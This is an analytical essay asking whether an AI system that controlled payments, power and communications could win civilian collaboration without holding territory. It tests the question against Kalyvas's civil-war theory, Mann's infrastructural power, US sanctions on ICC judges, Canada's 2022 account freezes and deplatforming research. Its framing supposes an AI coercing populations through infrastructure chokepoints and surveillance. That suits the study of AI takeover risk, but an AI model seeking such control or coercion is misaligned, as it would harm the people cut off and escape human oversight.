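# Can control of payments, power and communications replace control of territory?

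## How control of territory produces collaboration, and what control of infrastructure means

In civil wars, armed groups depend on civilians to feed and hide fighters, carry messages, report on enemies, or keep quiet about what they have seen. Political scientists call this help collaboration, without implying blame, and have found that it tends to follow territorial control, meaning that people help whichever side has armed men constantly present where they live. An AI system that gained control of payments, electricity and communications could watch people, cut them off and reconnect them, but it would have no soldiers to post in a village. The question is whether it could still get the collaboration that armed groups get from holding territory. Governments, companies, criminals and rebels have all used such systems to put pressure on people, sometimes from thousands of miles away, so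 there is evidence from past cases.

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas gives the most developed account of why control of territory produces collaboration. He studies irregular war, which has no front lines. The government controls some places, the rebels control others, and they share control of the rest.

### Collaboration and defection

Armies fighting rebels usually have far more men and weapons than the rebels but cannot find them. Kalyvas cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 led to any contact with insurgents. Civilians often know where the rebels are, which worries the rebels too, because the villagers who hide them can also give them away. So each side wants civilians to share information with it and withhold information from the other.

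Kalyvas treats this help as behaviour and makes few assumptions about what people feel, because the same person may appear to support both sides. In one account he quotes, a rice farmer in the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa could find himself playing the outraged peasant at a midnight rally of the Vietcong, the Communist insurgents. The next morning he could send his children to the new government school and vote in a local election. The Vietcong would count him among the 90 percent of villagers they reported as backing the revolution, and the village chief would count him among the more than 95 percent he reported as having voted.

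Each side would like everyone to help it and nobody to help its rival, but in practice it seeks active help from a few people and passive, exclusive help from the rest. At a minimum, it usually requires that people not betray it. One rule of thumb puts active helpers at only about 5 percent of a population, although in the parts of El Salvador that the political scientist Elisabeth Wood studied, about a third of the peasants who had not fled supported the insurgents.

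The opposite of collaboration is defection, and Kalyvas lists three forms of it. Noncompliance includes complaining, dodging taxes, shirking and running away, and either one person or a whole village can do it. Informing is the private act of an individual who passes information about one side to the other. A few informers can be enough; the Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet that the government controlled. Switching sides is public, and whole villages do it, for instance by setting up a militia against the rebels they used to feed. Kalyvas uses the word "defection" mainly for active help to the rival. A broader definition that includes simple refusal is more useful where the controller works through a bank or a power line, because bypassing the controller may be the easiest way to resist it.

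### Control first, then collaboration

Kalyvas mainly argues that the more control an actor has over a place, the more people there will collaborate with it and the fewer will defect. Control in this sense depends on who can move about safely. A government controls an area if its troops and administrators can go there safely day and night. Rebels control an area if they can keep the government out at all hours, so that it cannot tax or conscript people there. Contested zones fall between these two cases, and there a garrison may hold the village by day and the rebels may raid it by night.

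Scholars dispute whether control produces collaboration or collaboration produces control. Brovkin, a historian of the Russian Civil War, argued that an army of 100,000 could never have taken a territory of 40 million people in three months unless those people already resented their rulers. Kalyvas accepts that control and collaboration feed each other, and that prewar loyalties help to decide who holds what at the start, but he argues that collaboration then follows control. If rebels take a village, by force or because the villagers like them, collaboration with the rebels rises. If the army then drives the rebels out by purely military means, the villagers begin to collaborate with the army, even though they may still prefer the rebels. If the army stays long enough, their preferences may change as well.

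The most telling evidence comes from cases where the same people came under different control. During the Vietnam War, the government forcibly moved peasants into camps on territory it held. This turned many of them into Vietcong sympathisers, and some Vietcong cadres came into the camps with them, which worried American officials. Yet the camps never became a security problem, most refugees cooperated with the authorities, and the Vietcong sometimes bombed the camps. Nicaragua is a cleaner comparison. As guerrillas in the 1970s, the Sandinistas had the support of many mountain districts. Once in government, they held the towns firmly but had little presence in the mountains apart from occasional military activity, and many of the same districts supported the contra rebellion against them.

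Kalyvas calls much of this evidence anecdotal. He drew it from other people's histories, memoirs and fieldwork, and a reader who looked for counterexamples could probably find some. But the camps and the Nicaraguan mountains are hard to explain if loyalty alone decides whom people help.

### Seven routes

Kalyvas gives seven routes from control to collaboration, and the plainest is coercion. Whoever holds a place can find opponents there, who then flee, die or change sides, while everyone else adjusts to survive. During the Spanish Civil War, troops from both sides camped in the hills near the Castilian village of Valdemora and demanded food. The mayor collected an equal amount from every family and sent it to them. Several people in the area who refused such demands in 1936 were killed, and the villagers thought they had wasted their lives.

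Threats are much less effective when the other side can make them too. An actor in control can offer shielding, which means protecting the people who help it from punishment by its rival. The Germans could not offer this in parts of occupied Ukraine where they had no garrison nearby, so anyone inclined to work with them was exposed to reprisals by Soviet partisans. Occasional patrols were not credible protection, and some villages had yet to see a German soldier.

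After many years under one armed group, joining it may no longer feel like a choice. Kalyvas borrows the phrase "mechanical ascription" for cases where a group has had a near monopoly of information for so long that young people enlist as a matter of course. The writer Kevin Toolis repeatedly asked the Doris family in Coalisland, Northern Ireland, why Tony had joined the IRA, the republican armed group. The family could hardly make sense of the question, because to them describing life in Coalisland already answered it.

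Credibility is the fourth route. People would rather side with the eventual winner, and they judge who will win largely from what they see locally. In the Vietnamese province of Long An, during the war against the French, peasants saw landlords run away and village councillors travel with armed escorts. They also saw the councillors retreat to the soldiers' outposts at night, while the Viet Minh, the Communist-led independence movement, slept in the villages.

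Control also lets an actor deliver benefits. Rents in the South Vietnamese countryside fell as Vietcong control rose, and peasants near main roads and military posts paid much more. The Vietcong carried out land reform where they had the power to do it, which was often not where landlords exploited their tenants most.

A securely established administration can also monitor the population by registering inhabitants and noticing strangers. A German report of 1942 from the occupied Soviet Union recommended appointing reliable mayors and local policemen in villages that the army had just cleared of partisans. Together with German troops and secret field police nearby, these men screened all new arrivals, and the report credited them with preventing new bands from forming. A data network could register people far better than a village mayor, but its operator would still need police on the ground,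 which the mayor had.

The seventh route is reputation, which works through the rival's suspicion of people who live under the other side's control. During the Second World War, Japanese troops garrisoned the town of Tacloban on the Philippine island of Leyte. Guerrillas inferred that people who lived in a Japanese-held town must be pro-Japanese, and some told an acquaintance that they would kill any Tacloban man they caught. The townspeople grew afraid of the guerrillas, whatever they had thought of them before. Such fear can push people towards the occupier, even if they were first suspected only because of where they lived.

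Violence is most visible in the first of these routes, but Kalyvas thinks its indirect role in making the other six possible matters more.

### Why benefits lose to violence

An actor that controls electricity or payments can give or withhold a great deal, but Kalyvas expects benefits to influence civilians less as a war goes on. His argument depends on a rival who can kill. If one side offers a peasant land and the other will shoot him for taking it, he turns the land down, because few benefits outweigh a high risk of death. Civilians therefore come to collaborate less with the side they prefer and more with the side they fear. Commanders who face a feared rival learn this too, and would rather be feared than liked if they can't be both.

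War also drains local economies, so armed groups have less and less to hand out, while violence still requires few resources. In the Mekong Delta, wealthier peasants fled, which freed land for the Vietcong to redistribute, but the insecurity that drove them out also made the land dangerous and unprofitable to farm. Daily survival replaced land as the rural population's main concern. From 1957 to 1962 the Vietcong recruited mainly by persuasion, but later they often used an open, compulsory draft.

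Kalyvas's argument about fear applies to someone who controls a power grid wherever there is a rival enforcer, meaning an opposing authority that can physically punish people for collaborating. Where there is none, he gives no strong reason to expect that benefits will fail to win collaboration. His argument about scarcity may apply less well, since the controller of a working grid can restore power within minutes and at little cost. He also grants that fear alone cannot sustain rule in the long term, and treats fear as something that must be in place before loyalty can grow.

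### A constant and credible armed presence

For Kalyvas, the control that produces collaboration comes mostly from military strength, as far as the terrain allows. Governments tend to hold cities even when the inhabitants favour the rebels, and rebels tend to hold remote country even without its inhabitants' support. He writes that rule presupposes "a constant and credible armed presence", because an armed group can credibly threaten punishment only where it can keep its forces.

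To get people to collaborate, an army has to be present continuously and be expected to stay. A patrol can punish people while it is there, but it is gone by evening, and those who talked to it are left alone with the rebels. Soldiers whom everyone expects to withdraw are not much more effective. A British report from the Peloponnese in February 1949, near the end of the Greek Civil War, described villagers who were surly and suspicious for the first few days after government troops arrived. Once they realised that the troops had come to stay this time, their attitude changed completely and they began to supply intelligence.

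This kind of presence takes a great many men. In one part of the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans had fewer than 1,700 men for security duties across 43,000 square miles and more than 1,500 villages and collective farms, and they assigned only 300 of those men to active measures against the partisans. A Pakistani officer calculated that the army needed 375,640 men to deal with the insurgency in Bangladesh in 1971, but it had 41,060. Control of infrastructure seems to avoid this need for men, because the operator of a network can reach every connected household at once.

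Holding ground may also be only one kind of control. Corinna Jentzsch and Abbey Steele (2023) distinguish territorial control, a hold on a place, from social control, a hold on the people and how they behave. Northern Ireland shows that an armed group can have social control without secure control of the ground. British forces patrolled the province throughout the conflict, but the IRA still recruited in towns like Coalisland and could usually count on its neighbours' silence. Toolis attributes that silence partly to communal solidarity and partly to the knowledge that the paramilitaries would shoot an informer in the head. They had to be close by to carry out that threat, so the case doesn't show that an actor with no armed presence could have social control too.

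### Mann's infrastructural power

In sociology, "infrastructural power" means a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory, rather than power over grids and payment systems. Michael Mann (1984) defined it this way in *The autonomous power of the state*, with examples such as taxing incomes at source, keeping and recalling records on everyone, and enforcing a ruling almost anywhere within the day. He distinguished it from a second kind of state strength, despotic power, which is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society.

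A state can have much of one kind of power and little of the other. Roman emperors could in principle do nearly anything to a subject within reach, but most subjects were out of reach. The rulers of a modern democracy cannot seize a rival's property on a whim, but their tax office reaches everybody. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended to combine the two kinds of power, and medieval European kingdoms had little of either.

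Mann lists literacy, coinage, weights and measures, and fast communication among the techniques that have helped states to penetrate social life, but he insists that none of them belongs to the state by nature, so others can acquire them. For example, writing began in Mesopotamia as a way for officials to keep accounts in temple storehouses, but traders and village priests contributed more to its later development. Mann reserves for the state central authority over a bounded territory. "General Motors does not rule the territory around Detroit," he writes; it rules the assembly of cars, and some part of the prospects of its workers, shareholders and customers. An AI that ran a payment network would similarly control a function wherever people needed it, without having general authority over any place.

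Mann also ties infrastructural power to cooperation. States acquire it by doing something useful across a territory that other groups cannot do for themselves. At first those groups hand over resources freely. Despotism comes later, if they find that they cannot take the resources back. Schroeder's *Introduction* to *An Anatomy of Power*, a volume of essays on Mann, gives the later shorthand that despotic power is power "over" society and infrastructural power is power "through" it. Power through society runs in both directions, since organised groups can use the same channels to press their demands on the state. Cutting people off until they give in is much closer to despotic power, even when the state does it through infrastructure such as a fibre-optic cable.

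Mann also argues that military power has two ranges. Near the troops and along their lines of communication, it can control everyday behaviour. Over a far wider area, it can only set broad limits. Distant peoples who fear a punitive expedition pay tribute, perform ritual acts of submission and refrain from rebelling. Mann calls this "outward compliance". He saw the same pattern in the superpowers of his day, which could install friendly governments abroad but could not get them to follow instructions closely. Switching off a distant city's electricity resembles a punitive expedition, though it is faster and cheaper. If the resemblance holds, it should also win only outward compliance.

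Later work ties the concept somewhat less closely to the state. Soifer (2008), in *State Infrastructural Power*, found three ideas in Mann's definition: the capabilities of the central state, the reach of its institutions across territory, and its effects on society. As a rough model he multiplies the three, so a controller with superb central systems but no local institutions would have no infrastructural power. In a note, however, he adds that Kalyvas's book raises the possibility of nonstate actors having infrastructural power, which would fit with research on rebels who build states. Such rebels usually hold territory, so the note extends the concept only a little toward an actor that exists only on a network.

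More recently, Stokols and Kollar (2025) argue in *Extended state infrastructure power in an age of networked competition* that a state's infrastructural power is contingent because it depends on key domestic firms. In Thailand, for example, the conglomerate CP Group has used its connections in China to act as a go-between for the two countries and to obtain state infrastructure contracts. A bank, utility, telecoms firm or platform through which pressure reaches its target is also an intermediary with its own interests, and it may refuse an order, bargain over it, or carry it out more zealously than asked.

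Control of infrastructure also depends on territory. Cables and data centres have physical locations, and whoever has police there can generally get access to them. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) describes how states increasingly assert their sovereignty by intervening in the internet's physical and technical architecture, and groups these interventions into six strategies.

Infrastructural control is a better name for the narrower ability to monitor, ration, cut off or restore the payments, electricity or communications that others depend on. The term implies nothing about territory, legitimacy or who has this ability.

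### Chokepoints and panopticons

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* how a network can give someone this kind of control. Large networks tend to develop hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. Money, messages and goods could in theory travel by many paths, but in practice they pass through only a few.

A state with authority over a network's hub can deny others access to the network, which is called the chokepoint effect. It can also learn what others are doing by watching what passes through the hub. This is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every cell. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms even if they had no presence in the United States. Those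 firms had reason to take the sanctions seriously because the United States was so central to the global financial network.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state near a hub can exploit it only if the state also has legal authority over the hub's operators and domestic institutions suited to the purpose. They compare financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, with the internet. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies can together demand information (a "panopticon") and cut others off (a "chokepoint"), as long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can obtain information even without its allies' consent, but it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states.

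American officials can oblige a company to hand over data or drop a customer because the company is subject to law that courts and police enforce. This power can reach a bank in Tehran from a distance, but it depends on ordinary territorial control somewhere else. An AI would have to replace that legal authority with direct technical access to the company's systems, or with the willing cooperation of the people who run them.

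The second caution is that the targets differ. Farrell and Newman write about states that gather intelligence on adversaries, compel changes of policy and deter unwanted actions. A government that drops a policy under financial pressure has weighed the consequences. Its decision is different from that of a villager who tells a stranger where the neighbour's son is hiding and may have to live next to that neighbour afterwards. The panopticon effect does resemble Kalyvas's monitoring, and the chokepoint effect resembles a form of coercion or the withdrawal of a benefit, but neither protects an informer from armed retaliation.

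### Obedience, active collaboration and conviction

When pressure through infrastructure "works", it may have achieved any of three outcomes, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Obedience means doing what the controller demands and otherwise staying quiet. It is the lower end of what Kalyvas counts as collaboration, and people can obey a controller they hate. In the American Civil War, Southern towns under Union garrisons were short of food, fuel, clothing and medicine, and the shortages deepened the townspeople's already bitter hostility. Yet they posed less of a threat to the Union army than any other citizens of the occupied South, because Union soldiers were always there. A controller that could impose such shortages but had no garrison might make people angrier without keeping them quiet.

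Active collaboration means knowingly giving help that goes beyond submission, such as informing, recruiting, guarding or fighting. Informing is a particularly good sign of collaboration because a controller usually cannot tell what a person is holding back, and so depends on that person's willingness to come forward, although blackmail can sometimes extract information. Someone who keeps using the only working payment system has not collaborated with its owner, and neither has someone who does a paid job without knowing whom it serves.

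A change of conviction means that people come to believe the controller's cause is right, or at least see its side as their own, and would still do so if the pressure stopped. This happens slowly, and outsiders can easily mistake obedience for it. Kalyvas describes a town in northern Spain, deeply divided before the civil war, that happened to fall inside the Nationalist zone. The Nationalists decimated the local Republican leadership in the first days and drafted the young men, whatever their families' politics. Religious observance was a mark of support for the Nationalist cause, and the number of people who failed to fulfil their Easter duties dropped from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937 because of fear and repression. An observer that year could not have told from church attendance who had come to support the Nationalists and who was only afraid. The town became solidly Nationalist only with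 the next generation.

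## Cutting people off from payments: the International Criminal Court and the Canadian convoy

Since February 2025 the US government has tried to stop the International Criminal Court from investigating Americans and Israelis by cutting the court's officials off from banks, cards and online services. It has sent no soldiers or police to The Hague to put pressure on the judges. It asks only that the judges obey. They do not have to inform on anyone or agree with the United States, and no rival enforcer would punish them for giving in. If pressure through payments can work without an armed presence, it ought to have a fair chance here.

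The court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its 125 member states do not include the United States or Israel. Two of its cases led to the sanctions. In 2020 its appeals judges allowed an investigation in Afghanistan that could cover Americans' conduct. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza.

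### From one prosecutor to the whole court

In Executive Order 14203 of 6 February 2025, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court*, Trump (2025) declared such investigations a national emergency and authorised his government to freeze the property of foreigners who take part in them. The order's stated reasons are that neither the United States nor Israel has ever accepted the court's jurisdiction, that the warrants are baseless, and that the court exposes American soldiers to harassment and possible arrest. The court says it may try crimes committed on its members' territory whatever the suspect's nationality, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Afghanistan is a member, so on this view the court would not need US consent to try an American for a crime committed there.

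The administration first sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, the only person named in the order's annex. JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025) describes the next rounds of sanctions. The administration sanctioned four judges in June 2025, then the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, the French judge Nicolas Guillou and Khan's two deputies in August. In December it sanctioned two more judges, one Georgian and one Mongolian, who had voted to reject an Israeli appeal.

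The campaign widened in 2026. On 13 July the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced an effort to "dismantle" the court through more sanctions and pressure on member countries to leave, according to Human Rights Watch's *Rights Groups Sue Trump Administration Over Targeting ICC* (2026). In August the administration sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye, as Rowe reported in *Rubio sanctions ICC leaders to stop court from trying 'pretend offenses'* (2026). On 9 October the Treasury added the court itself to its sanctions list. By then the administration had sanctioned 17 people and organisations. Thirteen worked for the court, nine of them as judges. The others were Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, and three Palestinian human rights groups.

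The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that runs American sanctions, announced four exemptions on the day of the listing (*International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses*, 2026). Three cover telecommunications and business software, pensions, and the court's detainees. The fourth lets the court keep operating for 180 days, until 7 April 2027. Quell's *‘Piece by piece’* (2026) describes this as time for American firms to wind down their business with the court. The State Department said member states needed time to show progress on American demands, so the date is also a bargaining deadline. Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (IANS, *US sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026).

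### How an American order reaches a Dutch bank account

Prost told the journalist Deb Amos what a listing does to a person, and Amos published the account in *There Are No Bricks Here* (2026). Prost had previously spent five years as the UN official who heard appeals from people on the Security Council's al-Qaeda sanctions list. She is suing the US government, so she is an interested party, but other listed officials report much the same treatment.

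The process starts when the secretary of state decides that a foreigner has taken part in a forbidden investigation or helped someone who did. OFAC then adds the name to its list of Specially Designated Nationals, which also includes terrorists and drug traffickers. It gives no warning, because anyone who knew in advance could move their money. From that moment, American banks and companies must freeze whatever they hold for the listed person and may not pay them or provide them with services. The order also covers the foreign branches of American banks.

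Dutch, British and Canadian banks fall outside this prohibition, but two other clauses in Trump's order give them reason to worry. One forbids any transaction that "causes a violation", so a European bank may violate the order if it sends a listed person's money through an American bank. The other lets the government list anyone who provides a listed person with goods or services, such as a current account. Large international banks rely on American banks to settle payments in dollars. A bank that was listed would lose that access and much of its foreign business, whereas closing one judge's account costs it almost nothing. Individual Americans face a more direct threat, since breaking the prohibition can mean up to twenty years in prison, according to DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that has challenged the sanctions in court.

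This is why over-compliance is so common. Prost lost all her credit cards, although banks in the Netherlands and Canada had issued them. Some of the cancellations may have been ordinary compliance, since the largest card networks, Visa and Mastercard, are American companies. She still has a debit card and limited banking in both countries, but she cannot book a hotel, call an Uber or buy most things online. A debt collector pursued her after a transfer to pay a $15 bill for a French toll tag failed.

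Banks use software to compare the names on payments with OFAC's list, so any bank along a transfer's route can stop it. Two payments that Prost made in euros from the Netherlands to Britain never arrived. At least one was a wedding present for a young couple. She learned by email that the funds were on hold under an order of the American president and that she could apply to OFAC for a licence to get them back, which she refuses to do.

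The payment involved no dollars and did not start or end in the United States. In Novara Media's *ICC Judge Loses Access to Funds in UK Due to US Sanctions* (2026), Prost calls the freeze over-compliance and says the British government regards it as a decision for private industry. But she also told Amos that she believes the British branch of Bank of America handled the transfer as a correspondent, a bank that passes payments on for other banks. If she is right, the order bound the branch directly, and American law required the freeze. Her complaint would then be better aimed at Britain, for letting an American order take effect inside its banking system.

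The technology companies moved faster than the banks. Amazon cancelled Prost's accounts in Canada and the Netherlands, which she discovered when she asked her Alexa speaker about the weather and got no reply. Some of her colleagues lost their iCloud accounts and the personal files in them. Google has been erratic, and Google Maps cut Prost off while she was lost on a London street. Newsday reported that Khan's bank accounts were closed and that Microsoft cancelled his court email address. The technology companies are American, so the order applies to them even when the customer lives abroad.

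The sanctions also affect officials' families. A listed official's American husband or wife needs a licence from Washington to keep living with them. Prost says that without one, the spouse could be prosecuted for buying groceries. Children of her colleagues immediately lost their American visas. Prost found this harder to bear than anything that happened to her, and it is probably the strongest personal pressure the sanctions create. The armed groups Kalyvas describes also threaten families, but are able to kill family members.

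### Who gave way

Banks and technology firms obeyed at once, and often did more than the law required. Some American companies have cut off anyone they know to be working at the court, although its staff are not on the list. The scope of the October listing is unclear, and a cautious company will assume the broader reading. Prost understands it to cover the court only where it supports the Afghan and Palestinian investigations. The State Department's fact sheet, as summarised in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), has no such limit and describes all the court's property in American hands as frozen, subject to the licences.

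The judges have not visibly given way. Prost was still hearing cases in October 2026, Inskeep and Al-Waheidi reported in *What life under U.S. sanctions looks like for one ICC judge* (2026). Luz Ibáñez Carranza of Peru, who prosecuted terrorists and drug lords at home, said she would continue her work, according to Common Dreams' *ICC Judges 'Wiped Out Economically and Socially' by US Sanctions*. Such statements are easy to make, and a wavering judge would be unlikely to tell a reporter. Better evidence is that the two judges sanctioned in December 2025 had voted against Israel when six of their colleagues were already under sanctions, so they had a good idea of what might follow.

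Judges may also be unusually hard to coerce. They chose a profession that values independence above all, they serve fixed terms, and their host government supports them. Giving in might not help them much either. Prost is on the sanctions list for a ruling she joined in 2020, which she cannot take back, and her term ends in March 2027. A threat works best when the target can still do what is demanded and expects relief afterwards, and neither is clearly true for her.

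A few staff members have left. One senior British official in the prosecutor's office, whose family lives in the United States, said publicly that it was impossible to stay. Most have remained, including investigators and translators. American employees are most at risk because the order binds them personally. One of them, the prosecutor Eric Iverson, sued in 2025, and within days the government gave him a licence to keep working. Other Americans at the court could then get the same protection, but Prost says they have been worried again since October.

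There is no clear sign that the sanctions have deterred job applicants. Prost says the court receives thousands of applications for its advertised posts, although she gives no earlier figure for comparison. Colombia and Tanzania withdrew their candidates from the election of six new judges, and Prost thinks American pressure was probably the reason. The field was smaller than usual, though she still considered it strong, and one candidate told her that the sanctions had made her want the job more. If Prost is right about the two withdrawals, they are the clearest case of the campaign affecting who will sit on the court. The pressure would have worked through governments, which have trade and alliances to protect, rather than by cutting individuals off from payments.

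The member states have offered talks while defending the court's powers. Canada, Japan and six European countries issued a joint statement against the October sanctions. The members moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague, and on 7 December 2026 they unanimously approved terms for diplomatic contact with the United States. According to *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026), a contact group of up to 11 states will give priority to getting the threatening measures lifted. The assembly did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political or military leaders. Washington's deadline has therefore led to negotiations, and Washington may get more in the four months that remain.

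No judge is publicly known to have changed a vote because of the sanctions, and no ruling has been traced to them, but the court's work has suffered. In May 2025, JURIST's *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025) relayed reports that the court was slowly coming to a standstill, though later events show those reports were too gloomy. Reuters' *In Trump’s war on global justice* (2026) found that the sanctions had disrupted war crimes investigations. Open Society Justice Initiative, which represents Prost and her fellow plaintiffs, argues in *Kimberly Prost et al. v. Donald J. Trump et al* that the sanctions affect all the court's investigations, including those that don't involve Americans or Israelis. Prost thinks the court could do its judicial work on paper if it had to, but could not pay salaries without a bank.

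It is much harder to learn what the court has refrained from doing. A prosecutor who decides not to seek a warrant leaves no public trace, and may not know how much the fear of a frozen account influenced the decision. In the Afghan case, for example, Trump's first administration sanctioned the previous prosecutor in 2020, and President Biden lifted those sanctions in April 2021. That September, Khan gave the American part of the investigation low priority, citing limited resources and the gravity of crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State. Fear of new sanctions may or may not have influenced his decision.

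### Defences in American courts and in Europe

American judges have set the plainest limit on the sanctions so far. A federal court in Maine blocked enforcement against two plaintiffs because the order restricted far more speech than its purpose required, according to JNS's *Court freezes Trump’s ICC sanctions on basis of free speech violations*. The order would have forbidden them to help the prosecutor even with cases unconnected to the United States or its allies. In February 2026 a New York court permanently protected two law professors, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *U.S. Court Bars Enforcement of Sanctions that Undermine the Rule of Law* (2026). Hurowitz (2026) reports in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* that a ruling of 23 November protects all Americans who share evidence of Israeli war crimes with the ICC, whereas earlier rulings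 had protected only the people who sued.

Foreign judges have done less well. Prost, Solomy Balungi Bossa of Uganda and Reine Alapini-Gansou of Benin filed Open Society Justice Initiative's *Prost v. Trump Complaint* (2026) in June. According to JURIST's *ICC judges sue Trump for unconstitutional sanctions* (2026), they argued, among other things, that the order took their property without due process and exceeded the president's emergency powers. The New York judge has dismissed most of their claims, including the challenge to the order itself. The surviving claim is that the order cannot properly apply to judges at all. Prost, who told Amos "We don't choose what cases come in front of us," thinks this claim is their strongest.

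None of these rulings obliges a Dutch bank to give Prost a credit card, but the European Union's blocking statute might. It forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions once the EU has listed them in the statute's annex. The Dutch foreign minister has called the statute the "nuclear option", and his government has discussed with the European Commission how to activate it quickly. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) argues that the Commission should activate it before the 180-day licence runs out.

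The statute would expose a bank to penalties whether it complied with American sanctions or defied them, and the bank would probably choose based on which penalties it feared more. The EU used the statute in 2018 against renewed American sanctions on Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway. Protecting one court is a smaller task than protecting trade with a whole country, and a European bank with little American business could perhaps take it on, though it would still need other banks to accept its payments.

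### Canada's frozen accounts in February 2022

Canada used the same tool at home against people its police could also arrest. In late January 2022, truckers and other opponents of vaccine mandates and pandemic rules parked their vehicles in central Ottawa and stayed. Related protests blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor and Detroit. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988.

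One of the emergency orders required banks and other financial firms to stop dealing with anyone taking part in the banned protests. The firms needed no court order, and the government shielded them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force, gave them names, but the firms also had to check for themselves whether they held property belonging to anyone taking part. An early official count was 206 frozen accounts holding C$7.8 million, and the later figure was about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. The freezes affected only a small share of the thousands of people who had joined the protests, and the police said they had never given the banks a list of donors. The threat affected more people than the freezes did, because protesters whose accounts were still open could not be sure they would stay open.

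People whose accounts were frozen had no formal way to appeal. The finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, told them to leave the blockade if they wanted their accounts unfrozen. Once police had cleared the streets, they told the banks which people they no longer believed to be involved, and the banks began releasing the money. The government ended the emergency on 23 February, so most freezes lasted only days. Truckers could meet the government's demand by driving home, while Prost can do little about a ruling from 2020.

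A public inquiry led by the judge Paul Rouleau later examined the emergency. Finance officials told the inquiry they had meant the freezes to persuade protesters to leave. Rouleau found most of the emergency measures appropriate and effective, but he criticised the government for providing no clear procedure for getting off the list. The freezes also affected some relatives who had done nothing except share an account with a protester.

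Some people may have gone home to protect their savings, but it is very hard to say how many, because those who left before the police moved in could expect both frozen accounts and a police operation. On 18 February, three days after the freezing order took effect, officers from across the country began to clear central Ottawa. Over that weekend they arrested nearly 200 people and towed away dozens of vehicles. The protesters they had to remove had stayed despite the threat to their accounts. Police cleared the Ambassador Bridge on 13 February, the day before the government invoked the Act, so physical force was enough there without the freezes. None of the Canadian blockades shows whether freezing accounts would have been enough on its own.

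In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably in invoking the Act, and that the financial order had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in January 2026, nearly four years after the banks had unfrozen the accounts.

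## Cutting off communications: deplatforming and internet shutdowns

The judges in The Hague lost email and shopping accounts as a by-product of financial sanctions. A platform that bans a user, or a government that shuts down the internet, usually wants to stop people from being heard or from organising. Those people might give in, drift away, move elsewhere or fight harder. The evidence on individuals and groups comes mostly from deplatforming, in which companies, which have no police, remove accounts or whole websites that depend on them. The evidence on whole populations comes from governments that also had police and soldiers on the streets.

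### WikiLeaks and Parler

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began to release about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Within ten days Amazon had stopped hosting its site, and PayPal, MasterCard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. American politicians had demanded action, but no court had ordered the companies to act. WikiLeaks later said the blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue, and in October 2011 it suspended publication to raise money. But it never withdrew the cables, and volunteers quickly copied the site to more than a thousand other addresses. By September 2011 WikiLeaks had put the entire collection online without redactions.

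Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, made more concessions. It had grown partly by recruiting people who disliked Twitter's rules. *An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network* (2021) describes its "Twexit" campaign, which began after Twitter started flagging Trump's posts about the George Floyd protests. When Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple and Google dropped Parler's app and Amazon stopped hosting the site, saying Parler did too little about calls for violence. Parler was offline for about five weeks. It came back with a new host and the stricter rules it needed to return to Apple's app store.

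According to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023), existing users then wrote less toxic posts and shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles, though they linked to more questionable sources overall. Parler's managers gave way because they needed access to Apple's App Store and Apple had told them how to regain it. Parler's users had not agreed to Apple's terms, and those who disliked the new rules could go to Gab or Telegram, so some of the change may reflect which users stayed.

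### Lost reach and changed allegiance

After the Capitol attack, Twitter abruptly removed 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) followed a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Less misinformation circulated afterwards, both from the removed users and from people who had followed them. Many users who had shared misinformation but were not banned also left Twitter. In the panel, the number of users sharing QAnon conspiracy material fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

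The study cannot show how much of the fall the bans caused, because they came at the same time as the attack and Trump's departure from office. It also measured what people shared on Twitter, and a person who stops sharing a link may still believe its content.

The effects of Facebook's removals of hate groups' leaders are easier to separate from other events, because the removals happened on six occasions. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among affected people with the change among similar unaffected people over the same period. On average, the groups' audiences consumed and produced less hateful content after the removals. People on the edge of the audience disengaged, while those closest to the leaders showed signs of a backlash at first and then also engaged less. Both researchers worked for Facebook's parent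 company, Meta, and could not see what the same people did on other sites.

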